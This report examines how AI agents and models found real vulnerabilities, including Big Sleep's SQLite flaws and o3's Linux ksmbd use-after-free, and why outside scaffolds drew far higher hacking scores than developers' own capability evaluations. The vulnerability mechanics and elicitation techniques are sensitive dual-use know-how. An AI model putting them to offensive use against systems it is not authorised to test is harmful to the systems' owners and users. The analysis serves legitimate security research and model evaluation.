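Fuzzers had missed the flaw largely because they were not testing the faulty code. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, used a build of SQLite without the extension that generates number series. Another test set-up contained a version of the planning function from before the mistake. A third could have reached the flaw, but hardly anyone seemed to use it.

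The team then did its own fuzzing with AFL, a well-known tool. It followed the instructions in SQLite's documentation and checked that the starting inputs contained the two keywords that the crashing query needs. AFL had not found the flaw after 150 CPU-hours, or just over six days on one processor core. The team tried to make the task easier, for instance by adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary, but concluded that AFL would find the flaw quickly only if given an example very close to the crashing query. AFL favours inputs that reach new parts of the code, which did little to guide it towards this flaw.

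This comparison slightly favors the agent. The team admitted that AFL is not well suited to database queries, because most of the inputs it generates are invalid queries, which SQLite rejects at once. Six days on one core is also a small fuzzing effort. Without a figure for the agent's computing costs, we can't tell which method was cheaper.

The team called the results "highly experimental" and thought that a fuzzer built specifically for the target would probably be at least as effective at finding vulnerabilities. SQLite had been fuzzed for years, but the faulty version of this function had been fuzzed very little. Both points make the find weaker evidence that AI can outperform fuzzing than it might seem.

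Google's engineers still use both methods. Chrome's security team wrote in *Stronger with every update* (2026) that fuzzing remained especially good at finding bugs that arise when distant parts of the code interact.

### The attack that Google says it prevented

In July 2025, Google announced a second SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote in *A summer of security* (2025) that only "threat actors" had known of the flaw, that they were about to use it, and that Google had stopped them. He believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to directly foil an attack.

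In The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, a Google spokesperson said the company's threat intelligence analysts had found signs that attackers were preparing to use a zero-day but could not identify the flaw. They passed the clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find it. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, added in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (2025) that a human doing the same task would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand. She seems to be describing another search that started from a lead, though she did not say what the agent received.

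SQLite's developers fixed the flaw in version 3.50.2, in late June. The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* quotes their advisory, which says that an attacker who could feed arbitrary database commands to an application might make SQLite read past the end of an array. The need to supply arbitrary commands is a significant precondition, since many applications never let a stranger do this. Google called the flaw critical, but its severity score was 7.2 out of 10, and on that scale "critical" starts at 9.

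Google's claim that it foiled an attack is harder to check. Google would not tell reporters who the attackers were or what its analysts had found, and it refused to give technical details for SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*. SecurityWeek found no reports of attackers ever exploiting an SQLite flaw, and the US government's incomplete list of exploited vulnerabilities included none. This makes Google's story somewhat surprising but does not refute it, because an attack that Google prevented would leave no such record. Big Sleep plausibly found the flaw, given what it had done in 2024, but the only evidence that it stopped an attack is Google's own statement.

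### How many flaws has Big Sleep found?

In August 2025, Google's vice president of security, Heather Adkins, announced what she called the first 20 vulnerabilities found by Big Sleep, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*. They included flaws in the image editor ImageMagick and the audio and video library FFmpeg. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* also lists printer filters and the Redis database, but not SQLite, so the 20 flaws appear to be separate from the two in SQLite. The potential impact of the 20 flaws ranged from low to high. Big Sleep found and reproduced them by itself, and humans then verified them, according to Çelebi's (2025) *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection*.

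Google published no details of the 20 flaws because the developers had not fixed them yet. It could announce them anyway under a trial policy that Willis (2025) had set out a few days before. Project Zero and Big Sleep would name the affected product and the report date within about a week of reporting a flaw. The developers would still have 90 days to fix the flaw before Google described it publicly.

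That total of 20 appears to be the last that Google gave for Big Sleep alone. Its figures for 2026 combine results from several tools. The Chrome team wrote in July 2026 that Big Sleep had found bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code in 2025. It said that Big Sleep and CodeMender, a companion agent that repairs flaws, were now running every 24 hours on all new changes to the browser. In May 2026, the two agents stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities, at least one of them critical, from reaching users.

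According to the same post, Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. That total includes flaws that outsiders reported and flaws that another Gemini-based agent found. Google did not say how many came from Big Sleep.

The public record would not settle the matter either. Google's analysts note in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) that CVE entries have no standard tag for flaws that an AI found, and that cloud companies often fix such flaws without requesting a CVE number. Flaws that Big Sleep catches before release, as it did in 2024, may never get a CVE entry.

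### Inside or outside?

Google employees found the first SQLite flaw using Google's own model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, so this was not an outside discovery in the ordinary sense. But the model had already been released. Google announced it in February 2024, and customers were paying for it by the time Big Sleep ran that autumn.

The team counts as outside in the stricter sense only if none of its members had helped test the model before release. The team's account lists 16 contributors but does not make clear whether any of them had. Project Zero usually attacks software rather than assessing models, but Google DeepMind both built the model and did much of the safety testing. The find is best described as a late inside discovery by a different team in the same company.

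The SQLite find is weaker evidence about what outsiders could do with Gemini, because a customer would have had to build a comparable scaffold without help from the people who made the model. It is still good evidence about the model, and it doesn't depend on trusting Google, because SQLite's developers accepted the report and fixed the flaw.

*Gemini* (2023) describes Google's security tests of the generation of models before Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google gave the models capture-the-flag tasks and a command line. The stronger versions solved various entry-level tasks, but all of them struggled when a task required longer exploration and planning. Google also asked the models to identify vulnerabilities in the source code of individual functions and, separately, to pick out security fixes. It called their accuracy at both "notably low".

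These statements are about an older model, so the SQLite find cannot refute them. But it suggests that low accuracy at recognising flaws is a poor guide to what an agent can find. A model that reads a function once and gives an answer cannot test whether that answer is wrong. Big Sleep's first theory was vague and pointed to the wrong function, but the agent could run the program, and the crash led it to the right one. Variant analysis also removed much of the exploration at which the earlier models had failed.

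Google kept relying on capture-the-flag tasks after the SQLite find. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller and newer model, 50 unpublished tasks. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 hard ones, and the researchers judged its offensive abilities to fall short. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), published the same month as Walker's announcement, Google wrote that its best model still could not consistently complete about half of the medium and hard challenges.

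Those results could suggest that Google's models were not yet very good at finding vulnerabilities, while another part of the company was announcing zero-days. Both could be true, because capture-the-flag tasks do not test the kind of search that Big Sleep had done.

By July 2026, Google had made the team that found the SQLite flaw part of its own assessment of a model. Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) reports that the Big Sleep team evaluated Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which is designed to find vulnerabilities in large bodies of code, and that Google also tried the model on live changes to Chrome.

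## How did o3 find a Linux kernel flaw weeks after OpenAI rated it below "High"?

About six months after Big Sleep's SQLite find, security researcher Sean Heelan discovered a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, by sending source code to OpenAI's o3 model and reading the replies. OpenAI had released o3 only days earlier and had rated its hacking ability below High. Big Sleep, by contrast, had a debugger, a purpose-built scaffold and the support of a team of Google engineers.

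### What OpenAI had tested

OpenAI published its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) on 16 April, one day after it released the second version of its Preparedness Framework. Like the earlier o1-preview, o3 and the smaller o4-mini are reasoning models. OpenAI has since taken both out of production.

OpenAI tested the models on more than 100 public capture-the-flag tasks and gave them a Linux machine with the usual hacking tools. It reported only the runs without web browsing. The models scored far higher than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had tested eight months earlier on a similar but not identical set of tasks.

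| Level of task | GPT-4o, pass@10 | o4-mini, pass@12 | o3, pass@12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 19% | 80% | 89% |
| Collegiate | 0% | 55% | 68% |
| Professional | 1% | 41% | 59% |

OpenAI nevertheless concluded that neither new model did well enough on the professional tasks to count as "High". It did not say what score would have been enough.

It also introduced two cyber ranges. One imitated the network of a small online shop. The model started on one machine and had to use an unprotected server, stolen credentials and a known type of flaw in the shop's website to reach sensitive data in cloud storage. OpenAI pointed out that none of these steps was new. The difficulty was in discovering them and putting them in the right order. OpenAI designed the other range to be easier, with only two machines and a shorter route.

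OpenAI ran each range in three ways: with only the goal, with hints that gave a rough plan, and with part of the code needed for a solution. Both o3 and o4-mini usually succeeded when given the code, but neither completed either range without it, even with 12 attempts. In the online shop, the models reached the web server with hints but could not run their own code on it. On the easier range, o4-mini reached the last step without help but could not exploit the flaw there. OpenAI wrote that it therefore did not consider the models "a high autonomous operations risk".

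Before release, OpenAI also gave the models to Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. o3 solved 16 of the company's 19 easy challenges, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Its average success rate in vulnerability discovery and exploitation, a category that included analysing code, was 29%. Pattern Labs found that o3 sometimes treated a small setback as a serious failure and changed its whole strategy. The company concluded that o3 would give "only limited assistance to a moderately skilled cyberoffensive operator". The US and UK government institutes for AI safety and security also had early access for cyber tests, but OpenAI did not include their results alongside Pattern Labs'.

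OpenAI warned twice that its results were probably lower bounds. Better prompts, longer runs, further training or a different scaffold might bring out abilities that neither its own testers nor outside testers had seen.

### One prompt, a hundred times

Heelan had been looking for vulnerabilities in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol. A memory error there can be serious because other machines can send messages to ksmbd, which runs with the kernel's full control over the computer. He was searching by hand, as a break from building tools around language models. When o3 came out, he decided to test it on the flaws he had already found.

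Heelan wrote in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (2025), published on 22 May, that he used "no scaffolding, no agentic frameworks, no tool use". o3 could only read the code in the prompt and write a reply. Big Sleep could open other files, run SQLite and check whether its theories were right, but o3 could not do the same with ksmbd.

The first test used a flaw in how ksmbd handles Kerberos, a widely used login system. When somebody logs in, ksmbd opens a session and stores a record of the user. If a login request arrives for a session that is already valid, ksmbd frees the old record so that it can be replaced. In some circumstances the replacement never happens and other code then uses the freed record, which is an error called a use-after-free. To find it, a model had to work out how a session could be in the right state, how the replacement could fail,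 and what else might still need the record. Heelan thought the flaw was "not trivial", but he could have explained it to a colleague in ten minutes.

He wanted to select the code by a rule that an automated tool could follow. He took the part of ksmbd that handles this one command and added every function it calls, directly or indirectly, to a depth of three. He also included the code that receives messages and closes connections, because o3 would otherwise have had to infer how the data got there. This came to about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens.

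In the prompt, Heelan told o3 to look for use-after-free errors and explained what ksmbd does and who might attack it. He also urged o3 to report nothing rather than a false alarm. He had not run enough trials to know whether any of this helped, and compared writing the prompt to "saying a prayer".

He ran o3 on the same material 100 times. It found the Kerberos flaw in 8 runs, and in 66 it concluded that there was no flaw. He counted another 28 reports as false positives. These figures add up to 102, so at least one may be slightly off, or a run may have produced more than one report.

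Heelan ran the same test on two models from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none. He described o3 as a twofold to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but the numbers are too small to establish that. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least as wide as o3's 8 successes to Sonnet 3.7's 3 would still appear about one time in five. The advantage over Sonnet 3.5 is much harder to explain by chance, since a gap of 8 to 0 would appear less than one time in a hundred if those two models were equally good.

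For the second test, Heelan gave o3 the code for all of ksmbd's commands at once, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens. He wanted to know whether a tool could pass whole files to the model. o3 found the Kerberos flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but in the other replies he found a report of a flaw he had not known about.

### A record that two connections share

SMB lets a client attach several connections to one session. These connections share a single user record, which caused the new flaw, CVE-2025-37899.

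Suppose a client has two connections to the server. It sends a file-write request over the first one, and ksmbd starts processing it, which requires reading the user record. Before ksmbd finishes, the client logs off over the second connection. The logoff code waits for unfinished requests on its own connection but doesn't check the other one. It then frees the user record, and the first request keeps using the freed memory.

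o3 identified both mistakes behind this. Its report said that the logoff code waited for the wrong set of requests. It also said that ksmbd keeps count of who is using a session, so that nothing frees the session too early, but keeps no such count for the user record inside it. Heelan believed this was the first public account of a language model finding a flaw of this nature. No single function is obviously wrong, and the error appears only when two things happen at the same time.

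The report also showed Heelan that his own fix for the Kerberos flaw was inadequate. He had proposed erasing the pointer to the user record straight after freeing it, so that later code would find nothing there. The logoff code already did this and was still vulnerable, because another connection could use the record after it was freed but before the pointer was erased. Heelan had exploited the same feature of SMB in an earlier flaw, but had not thought of it this time. He went back to o3's reports from the first test and found that some contained the same mistake, while others identified the problem with shared sessions. In theory, he would have written a better fix with o3's help, but he admitted that, with so many false reports to get through, he might not have read the right one carefully enough.

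The maintainers quickly accepted Heelan's patch to *ksmbd* (2025), which deletes the four lines that freed the record at logoff. It entered the code on 25 April, so he must have found the flaw within nine days of o3's release. The public entry followed on 20 May, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025). Version 6.6 of the kernel, an older line, still lacked the repair in late November, when Nazar Kalashnikov proposed a patch to add it.

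The severity of the flaw is less clear. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-37899*, a page from a company that sells a version of Linux, lists three severity scores out of 10. The CVE programme gives the flaw 8.8, assuming that an attacker can reach it over a network and gain full control. The US government's vulnerability database gives it 7.8, assuming that the attacker is already on the machine. Red Hat gives it a preliminary 4.7, assuming that an attacker on the machine could at most crash it, and only with difficulty. All three scores are based on an attacker who already has basic privileges, such as an ordinary user account.

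Heelan did not report building an exploit, which would have settled much of this, or making the kernel crash. o3 wrote that the flaw could let an attacker run any code inside the kernel, but it based this on reading the code, not on a test. The maintainers were more cautious. Torvalds's *Merge tag 'v6.15-rc4-ksmbd-server-fixes'*, which brought the fixes for both flaws into the main kernel, calls the flaws "potential use after frees".

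### What an 8% success rate is worth

In the first test, o3 produced about 36 reports, 8 of them true. The share of reports that are true is called precision:

8 / (8 + 28) = 22%

Correcting for the two surplus runs would hardly change this. If only 26 of the reports were false, precision would be 24%.

Somebody who wants to be fairly sure of finding the flaw can run the model more often. With an 8% chance of success per run, the pass@k formula gives

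1 - 0.92^28 = 90%

So 28 runs are enough for a 90% chance of at least one correct report. They would produce about ten reports, roughly two true and eight false. An expert could read ten short reports in an afternoon. Without them, the expert would have to read 3,300 lines of code with no leads.

With all the commands in the prompt, the success rate for the same flaw fell to 1%, and it takes 230 runs to reach the same chance:

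1 - 0.99^230 = 90%

Heelan did not publish the number of false reports in this test. If o3 produced them at the same rate as before, 230 runs would yield about 64, along with two or three correct reports. The 1% is also a very rough estimate, because it comes from one success in 100 runs. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5%, so the number of runs needed could range from 45 to several thousand.

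It is uncertain how often o3 found the new flaw. Willison (2025) put it at 1 run in 100. Heelan mentioned "a report" without giving a count. He did put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1:50, which would fit one report of each flaw in 100 runs.

Given these figures, people could disagree about whether o3 had "found" anything. On Lobsters, a forum for programmers, a user called grayhatter commented in ohrv's thread about the post that the word was a stretch at 8%, let alone at 1%, and dismissed the post as clickbait. That criticism would be fair if somebody had to trust o3's answer from a single run, but a researcher who can repeat the run cheaply and recognise a correct report still gets the flaw. The low rate means paying for more runs and spending more time reading reports, and whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on the reading.

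### Did Heelan do the hard part?

Another user in the Lobsters thread complained that Heelan had already found the vulnerability himself, and suggested that this was like adjusting a question until a model gives the answer you want. Heelan had indeed found the Kerberos flaw himself, and used it as a benchmark for that reason, but he did not know about the logoff flaw and so could not have steered o3 towards it.

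A more serious objection is that the two flaws are so alike. A reader named Ryan commented on Heelan's post that it was no surprise to find a new flaw "semantically related" to the old one. He said that Heelan, not o3, had made the discovery, by going through the model's false positives. He also thought it reckless to tell security workers that language models understand or reason about code.

Heelan replied that he was making no claim about human-like understanding, and was happy to replace "comprehend" with "solve", a word he would also use for a fuzzer. He cared about whether the tool was useful, and argued that if you can verify the results, it doesn't matter if 99% of them are nonsense. He found it more helpful to think of a language model as something like a fuzzer, which you run many times to see what comes out.

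That answers the complaint about wording, but the flaws themselves are also alike. In both, ksmbd frees the same user record while something else may still need it. Still, it is hard to see how o3 could have copied one from the other. By Heelan's account, the prompt did not mention the Kerberos flaw. The maintainers merged the fixes for both flaws in one batch after o3's release, so it is very unlikely that either flaw was in o3's training data. The report on the logoff flaw also gives a specific sequence of events across two connections, which would be remarkable to arrive at by chance.

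But Heelan had narrowed the search by telling o3 which type of error to look for and choosing a part of the kernel where that error was common. An earlier *ksmbd* patch by Namjae Jeon had fixed a different use-after-free in the same logoff code, reported through the security company Trend Micro. Jeon's *ksmbd* patch of 1 April 2025 fixed another use-after-free, which Heelan had reported, involving sessions and multiple connections. Someone who knew this history would have expected similar flaws nearby. The Big Sleep team had used much the same reasoning to choose its starting points in SQLite.

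But the history also counts in o3's favour. Jeon's earlier patch to the logoff code had added a count of who is using a session, but not a count of who is using the user record inside it. At least one outside researcher and the maintainer had examined this function for this type of error and missed the second flaw. Heelan missed it too, though he had studied the surrounding code closely enough to find two similar flaws.

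#### Choosing the code

In the first test, Heelan used his knowledge of the flaw to write the prompt. He picked the command that contained it and a depth of three, which was enough to include all the code involved. An automated tool could follow the same rule, but it would have to try every command, and its user would not know in advance that three was the right depth.

This objection is weaker for the second test. Heelan included every command, so an automated tool could have put together much the same prompt without knowing where the flaw was. But he still chose ksmbd out of the entire kernel, of which 12,000 lines is a tiny part. The experiment doesn't show how o3 would have done on code that an expert had no reason to suspect. The drop from 8 successes to 1 as the code grew about fourfold suggests that o3 would have struggled with much larger prompts, although a tool could avoid those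 by sending the code in pieces.

#### Sifting the reports

The strongest objection came from Retr0id, a user in the Hacker News discussion *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday*, who pointed out that Heelan knew this code very well and was therefore well placed to separate real flaws from false reports. Retr0id thought automating that step would be "where the real wins are". Someone with less experience could have thrown away the correct report with the false ones, or sent them all to the maintainers. Another user noted that open-source projects were already receiving many worthless reports of this sort.

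A third participant, moyix, proposed letting the model write inputs and send them to an unmodified copy of ksmbd. KASAN, the kernel's built-in detector for memory errors, would raise an alarm when an input triggered a real error, so no human would have to judge whether the model's explanation was plausible. This should work well for many memory errors. The logoff flaw would be harder to confirm, because KASAN would detect it only if the two connections acted at just the right moments, and a failed attempt would not prove that the model's report was false.

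Researchers have since built systems along these lines. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) describes ReproCue, which takes an AI-written review of kernel code and tries to produce a program that triggers the reported bug. A crash counts only if it matches the failure in the review, since a different crash would not confirm the report. ReproCue produced matching crashes for 49 reviews, and the researchers sent the programs to the kernel developers' mailing lists. This makes Heelan's argument that nonsense is harmless once you can filter it more convincing, but in May 2025 he did the filtering himself.

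### Was the system card wrong?

To rate High for its vulnerability work, a model had to automate both finding flaws and exploiting them. o3 did part of the finding, but Heelan chose the target, assembled the code and picked out the correct report, so the process was far from automatic. Neither he nor o3 exploited the flaw. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* later described a High model more plainly, as one that can develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A written report of a flaw that may or may not be exploitable falls well short of both.

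The threshold's purpose also supports the rating. OpenAI wrote the framework to guard against "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One flaw in a file-sharing component, found with an expert's help and fixed before anyone announced it, falls far short of that. On the evidence from Heelan's experiment, the rating of below "High" was correct.

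OpenAI's tests were nonetheless a poor guide to whether o3 could do what Heelan asked of it. The cyber ranges tested the other route to High, automating whole operations. o3's failure there was evidence about its planning and persistence, which mattered little for reading ksmbd. The capture-the-flag tasks did require finding flaws, but only in small targets, and o3 earned no credit for a flaw it spotted but could not exploit. OpenAI reported no test of its own in which a model had to find flaws by reading thousands of lines of real software.

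Pattern Labs did include code analysis in its challenges, and Irregular has since described how the models sometimes received a target's source code and compiled their own copy to experiment on. But the published 29% is an average over discovery and exploitation, and over tasks that also involved cryptography and reverse engineering compiled programs. A model that read code well but exploited it badly might have got the same score as one with the opposite strengths.

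OpenAI's warnings that its scores were lower bounds do not fully explain the gap either. OpenAI said that more elaborate scaffolds or better prompts might raise the scores, but Heelan used a simpler set-up than OpenAI had, with no tools and a prompt he had barely tuned. He also gave o3 a different job. Running the capture-the-flag tasks better would not have shown OpenAI how often o3 could find a use-after-free in kernel code. OpenAI could have measured that with a version of Heelan's first test, which required only a recent flaw, the code around it and a hundred requests to the model.

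Pattern Labs' verdict also still holds, because it concerned moderately skilled operators, who would have had trouble telling the two true reports from the eight false ones. Heelan was writing about experts, and he thought o3 could now make them "significantly more efficient and effective". OpenAI had published nothing on how much the model would help experts find flaws in real code.

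## Why do outside teams get more out of a model than its developer's tests did?

Heelan found a kernel flaw with o3 by giving the model a task that OpenAI had not reported testing. But even when two groups give models the same task, they can report very different scores because one group is better at eliciting the models' abilities. Three disagreements from 2024 and 2025 show how large that effect can be and how easy it is to overstate.

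### Meta's tests and Google's tools

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024), a paper from Meta, which develops the Llama models, introduced tests of how well language models could write exploits for small programs with planted flaws. The researchers generated most of the programs at random so that no model could have memorised the answers. In the buffer overflow tests, the model had to write past the end of a buffer and leave a particular value in a neighbouring variable. It earned half a point for changing the variable at all. In the harder memory tests, it had to make the program crash.

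GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1 on the buffer overflow tests and 0.16 on the memory tests. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states", though they expected scores to rise as models got better at coding.

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Google's Project Zero reran both sets of tests in Naptime, the scaffold that later became Big Sleep. Meta had shown the model a whole program and required it to reply with only the answer, so the model could not reason in writing, run the program or fix an answer that was nearly right. In Naptime it could do all three, using a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger over up to 16 steps per attempt. When the model reported success, the scaffold automatically checked the result.

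| Test | Set-up | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| | Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| | Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Memory corruption | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| | Same, with error detector, 1 attempt | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| | Same, with error detector, 20 attempts | 0.42 | 0.35 |
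| | Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| | Naptime, 20 attempts | 0.76 | 0.60 |

On the buffer overflow tests, most of the improvement came from the tools and the room to reason. GPT-4 Turbo reached only 0.20 in twenty attempts with Meta's prompt, all of it in half-points, but reached 0.71 in a single attempt with Naptime.

For the memory tests, Glazunov and Brand first added a detector that stops a program as soon as it misuses memory, and left the rest of Meta's set-up unchanged. This doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score. The model itself had not changed, so presumably about half of the errors it triggered had caused no visible crash and Meta's scoring had missed them.

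Google's researchers then noticed that many of the test programs could easily be crashed in a way nobody had intended. When they removed this flaw and reran the tests, GPT-4 Turbo's best score in Naptime fell from 0.76 to 0.55. With Meta's prompt, the detector and 20 attempts, it scored 0.32 in the rerun, so Naptime improved its score by a factor of about 1.7. Google advertised a gain of "up to 20x", but that figure applies only to the buffer overflow tests and compares Meta's single answers with ten or more attempts in Naptime.

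Glazunov and Brand showed that Meta's scores greatly understated what GPT-4 Turbo could do on these tests, but they largely agreed with Meta's practical conclusion. They thought that models still needed substantial progress before they could affect a security researcher's daily work, because each test program was guaranteed to contain a flaw, while much of real research is finding the right place to look. But only four months later, Big Sleep used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find its SQLite flaw.

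Meta had not built GPT-4 Turbo, and neither had Google, so here one outsider was correcting another.

### From 29% to 95% on InterCode

*InterCode* (2023) introduced a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks taken from picoCTF, a practice site at high-school level. In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of the 81 tasks they used, or 29%, according to Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. In December, Turtayev's team at Palisade Research, a group that studies the hacking abilities of AI, reported solving 81 of 85, or 95%. (Both teams had left out tasks that were broken or needed web pages that no longer existed.)

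The two teams used different models, so the gap combines a newer model with a better set-up. Palisade's own experiments help to separate them.

| Model | Set-up | Solved, of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic, 1 attempt | 26 |
| GPT-4 | Basic, 1 attempt | 40 |
| o1-preview | Basic, 1 attempt | 49 |
| GPT-4o | Basic, 10 attempts | 43 |
| GPT-4o mini, o1-preview for planning | Full agent, 5 attempts | 71 |
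| GPT-4o throughout | Full agent, 5 attempts | 79 |
| GPT-4o, o1-preview for planning | Full agent, 5 attempts | 81 |

The basic set-up allowed ten actions per attempt and showed the model only the first 500 characters of each result. The full agent allowed up to 30 turns and gave the model more hacking tools. The model also wrote down a thought before each action and paused once to make a plan.

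GPT-4o solved 31% of the tasks with one attempt in the basic set-up, about the same share as Gemini 1.0, but it solved 93% in the full agent without help from o1-preview. So the set-up probably explains most of the gap between 29% and 95%. The model also mattered. o1-preview solved 23 more tasks than GPT-4o in the basic set-up, and the small GPT-4o mini solved ten fewer in the full agent. Nobody reran Gemini 1.0 in Palisade's agent, and it might have gained less, since Glazunov and Brand found that smaller models struggled to use Naptime's tools reliably.

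Some of the problems Turtayev and colleagues fixed had little to do with hacking. Under the ten-turn limit, agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. When the researchers restored the original way of reading the model's commands, the full agent solved eight fewer tasks, a larger drop than from any other change to the scaffold. A tester who sees only the final score can easily mistake failures like these for a lack of skill.

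Palisade's 93% is also a good reason to think that GPT-4o could have done better than the 19% it scored on OpenAI's own high-school tasks. It does not show what GPT-4o would have scored on them, because OpenAI's tasks were different and may well have been harder.

### GPT-5 in XBOW's system

GPT-5 is the only one of the three cases in which a developer and an outsider tested the same model. XBOW sells an automated system that tries to break into a customer's website and reports how it got in. About a week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, XBOW announced that the model had doubled the system's performance.

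OpenAI's system card, quoted by de Moor and Ziegler (2025) in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, states that GPT-5 did not reach the High threshold and performed "comparably to OpenAI o3" on capture-the-flag tasks. It scored slightly below o3, and neither model could complete any of OpenAI's cyber ranges unaided.

XBOW compared GPT-5 with its previous best engine, a combination of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

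| Measure | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Median number of steps to an exploit | 24 | 17 |
| Share of the other engine's findings that it found in a single run | 23% | 70% |
| False positives for file-reading flaws | 18% | 0% |

XBOW also ran the system on live websites whose owners invite such testing through the HackerOne platform. It hacked nearly twice as many of them with GPT-5 as it had in the same amount of time a week earlier.

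Only that live result comes close to a doubling. On the benchmark, the improvement was

79 / 55 = 1.44

and the number of steps fell by a similar factor. The rate of misses did more than halve, from 45% to 21%, so a company that preferred to count misses could defend the headline. (XBOW (2026) later did count them, crediting GPT-5.5 with 75% fewer misses than GPT-5.) The overlap figures would mean that GPT-5 found about three times as many flaws, since 70 / 23 is about 3, but only if both percentages describe the same two sets of findings. De Moor and Ziegler did not make that clear. The live comparison rests on one short run per engine.

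A bigger problem is that XBOW kept its own scaffold and swapped the model, which measures how much better GPT-5 was than Sonnet and Gemini. To show that the scaffold had brought out "hidden" power, XBOW would have had to run GPT-5 with and without XBOW's system on the same targets, and it published no such comparison. An earlier XBOW post, *Agents Built From Alloys* (Ziegler, 2025), is somewhat better evidence for the scaffold. It reported that combining models in one agent had helped to raise XBOW's success rate from 25% to 55%, though some of that gain may have come from newer models.

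OpenAI's tests found GPT-5 and o3 about equal, but de Moor and Ziegler remarked in passing that they "didn't get much joy out of o3" in the same system where GPT-5 did well. They gave no score for o3. If the remark is accurate, OpenAI's tests missed a difference between the two models that matters a great deal for hacking websites.

De Moor and Ziegler offered the plausible explanation that finding a flaw in a website is mostly exploration, and that early reasoning models tended to keep thinking when they should have been gathering information. The two once watched DeepSeek's R1 reason for many minutes before it sent the site a single request. GPT-5, by contrast, gathered information while anticipating what it might find, and it could write long sequences of commands that worked.

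XBOW also wrote that it was not disputing OpenAI's assessment. The two companies' findings are consistent, because OpenAI had said that GPT-5 failed without aid and that a better scaffold might well raise its scores, and XBOW's software supplied that aid. However, XBOW has a commercial interest in claiming that its platform made the difference, and nobody outside the company can check its internal benchmark.

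Irregular, one of two other groups that tested GPT-5, was hired by OpenAI. It found that GPT-5 planned better than earlier models but was unreliable. The model sometimes identified the right approach but didn't follow it, apparently because it judged it unlikely to work. A system that runs several agents against the same target can make up for such lapses.

Palisade entered GPT-5 in live hacking contests. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that it finished 25th in one of the year's hardest, ahead of 93% of the human competition and one place behind the team ranked third in the world. It solved fairly advanced challenges in 20 to 40 minutes. The challenges were new, so GPT-5 could hardly have memorised the answers. The result is consistent with OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was about as good as o3, but a reader of that claim would probably not have expected GPT-5 to do this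 well.

### What a better set-up changes

#### Tools

The buffer overflow tests are the clearest evidence that tools matter, but they used 2024 models, which are now obsolete. More recently, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, tested whether agents could find 64 known vulnerable functions in compiled Windows programs without source code. Their own agent, SLYP, found all 64. Two ordinary coding agents used their default tools, and OpenAI's Codex found 61 while Anthropic's Claude Code found 49.

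The researchers then asked the agents to prove the flaws by crashing the program under a debugger. SLYP succeeded in 67.5% of cases, while the default agents never did. The default agents became competitive once they had SLYP's tools. Someone who had tested only the default agents would have concluded that the models could find these flaws but not prove them, although the main thing they lacked was a debugger.

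#### Attempts and budget

Extra attempts help most when the agent can do something different with each one. On the corrected memory tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with Meta's prompt after both ten and twenty attempts. With Naptime, its score rose from 0.32 on one attempt to 0.55 on twenty. Longer attempts also helped. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.60 on the original memory tests with 16 steps per attempt and 0.76 with 32.

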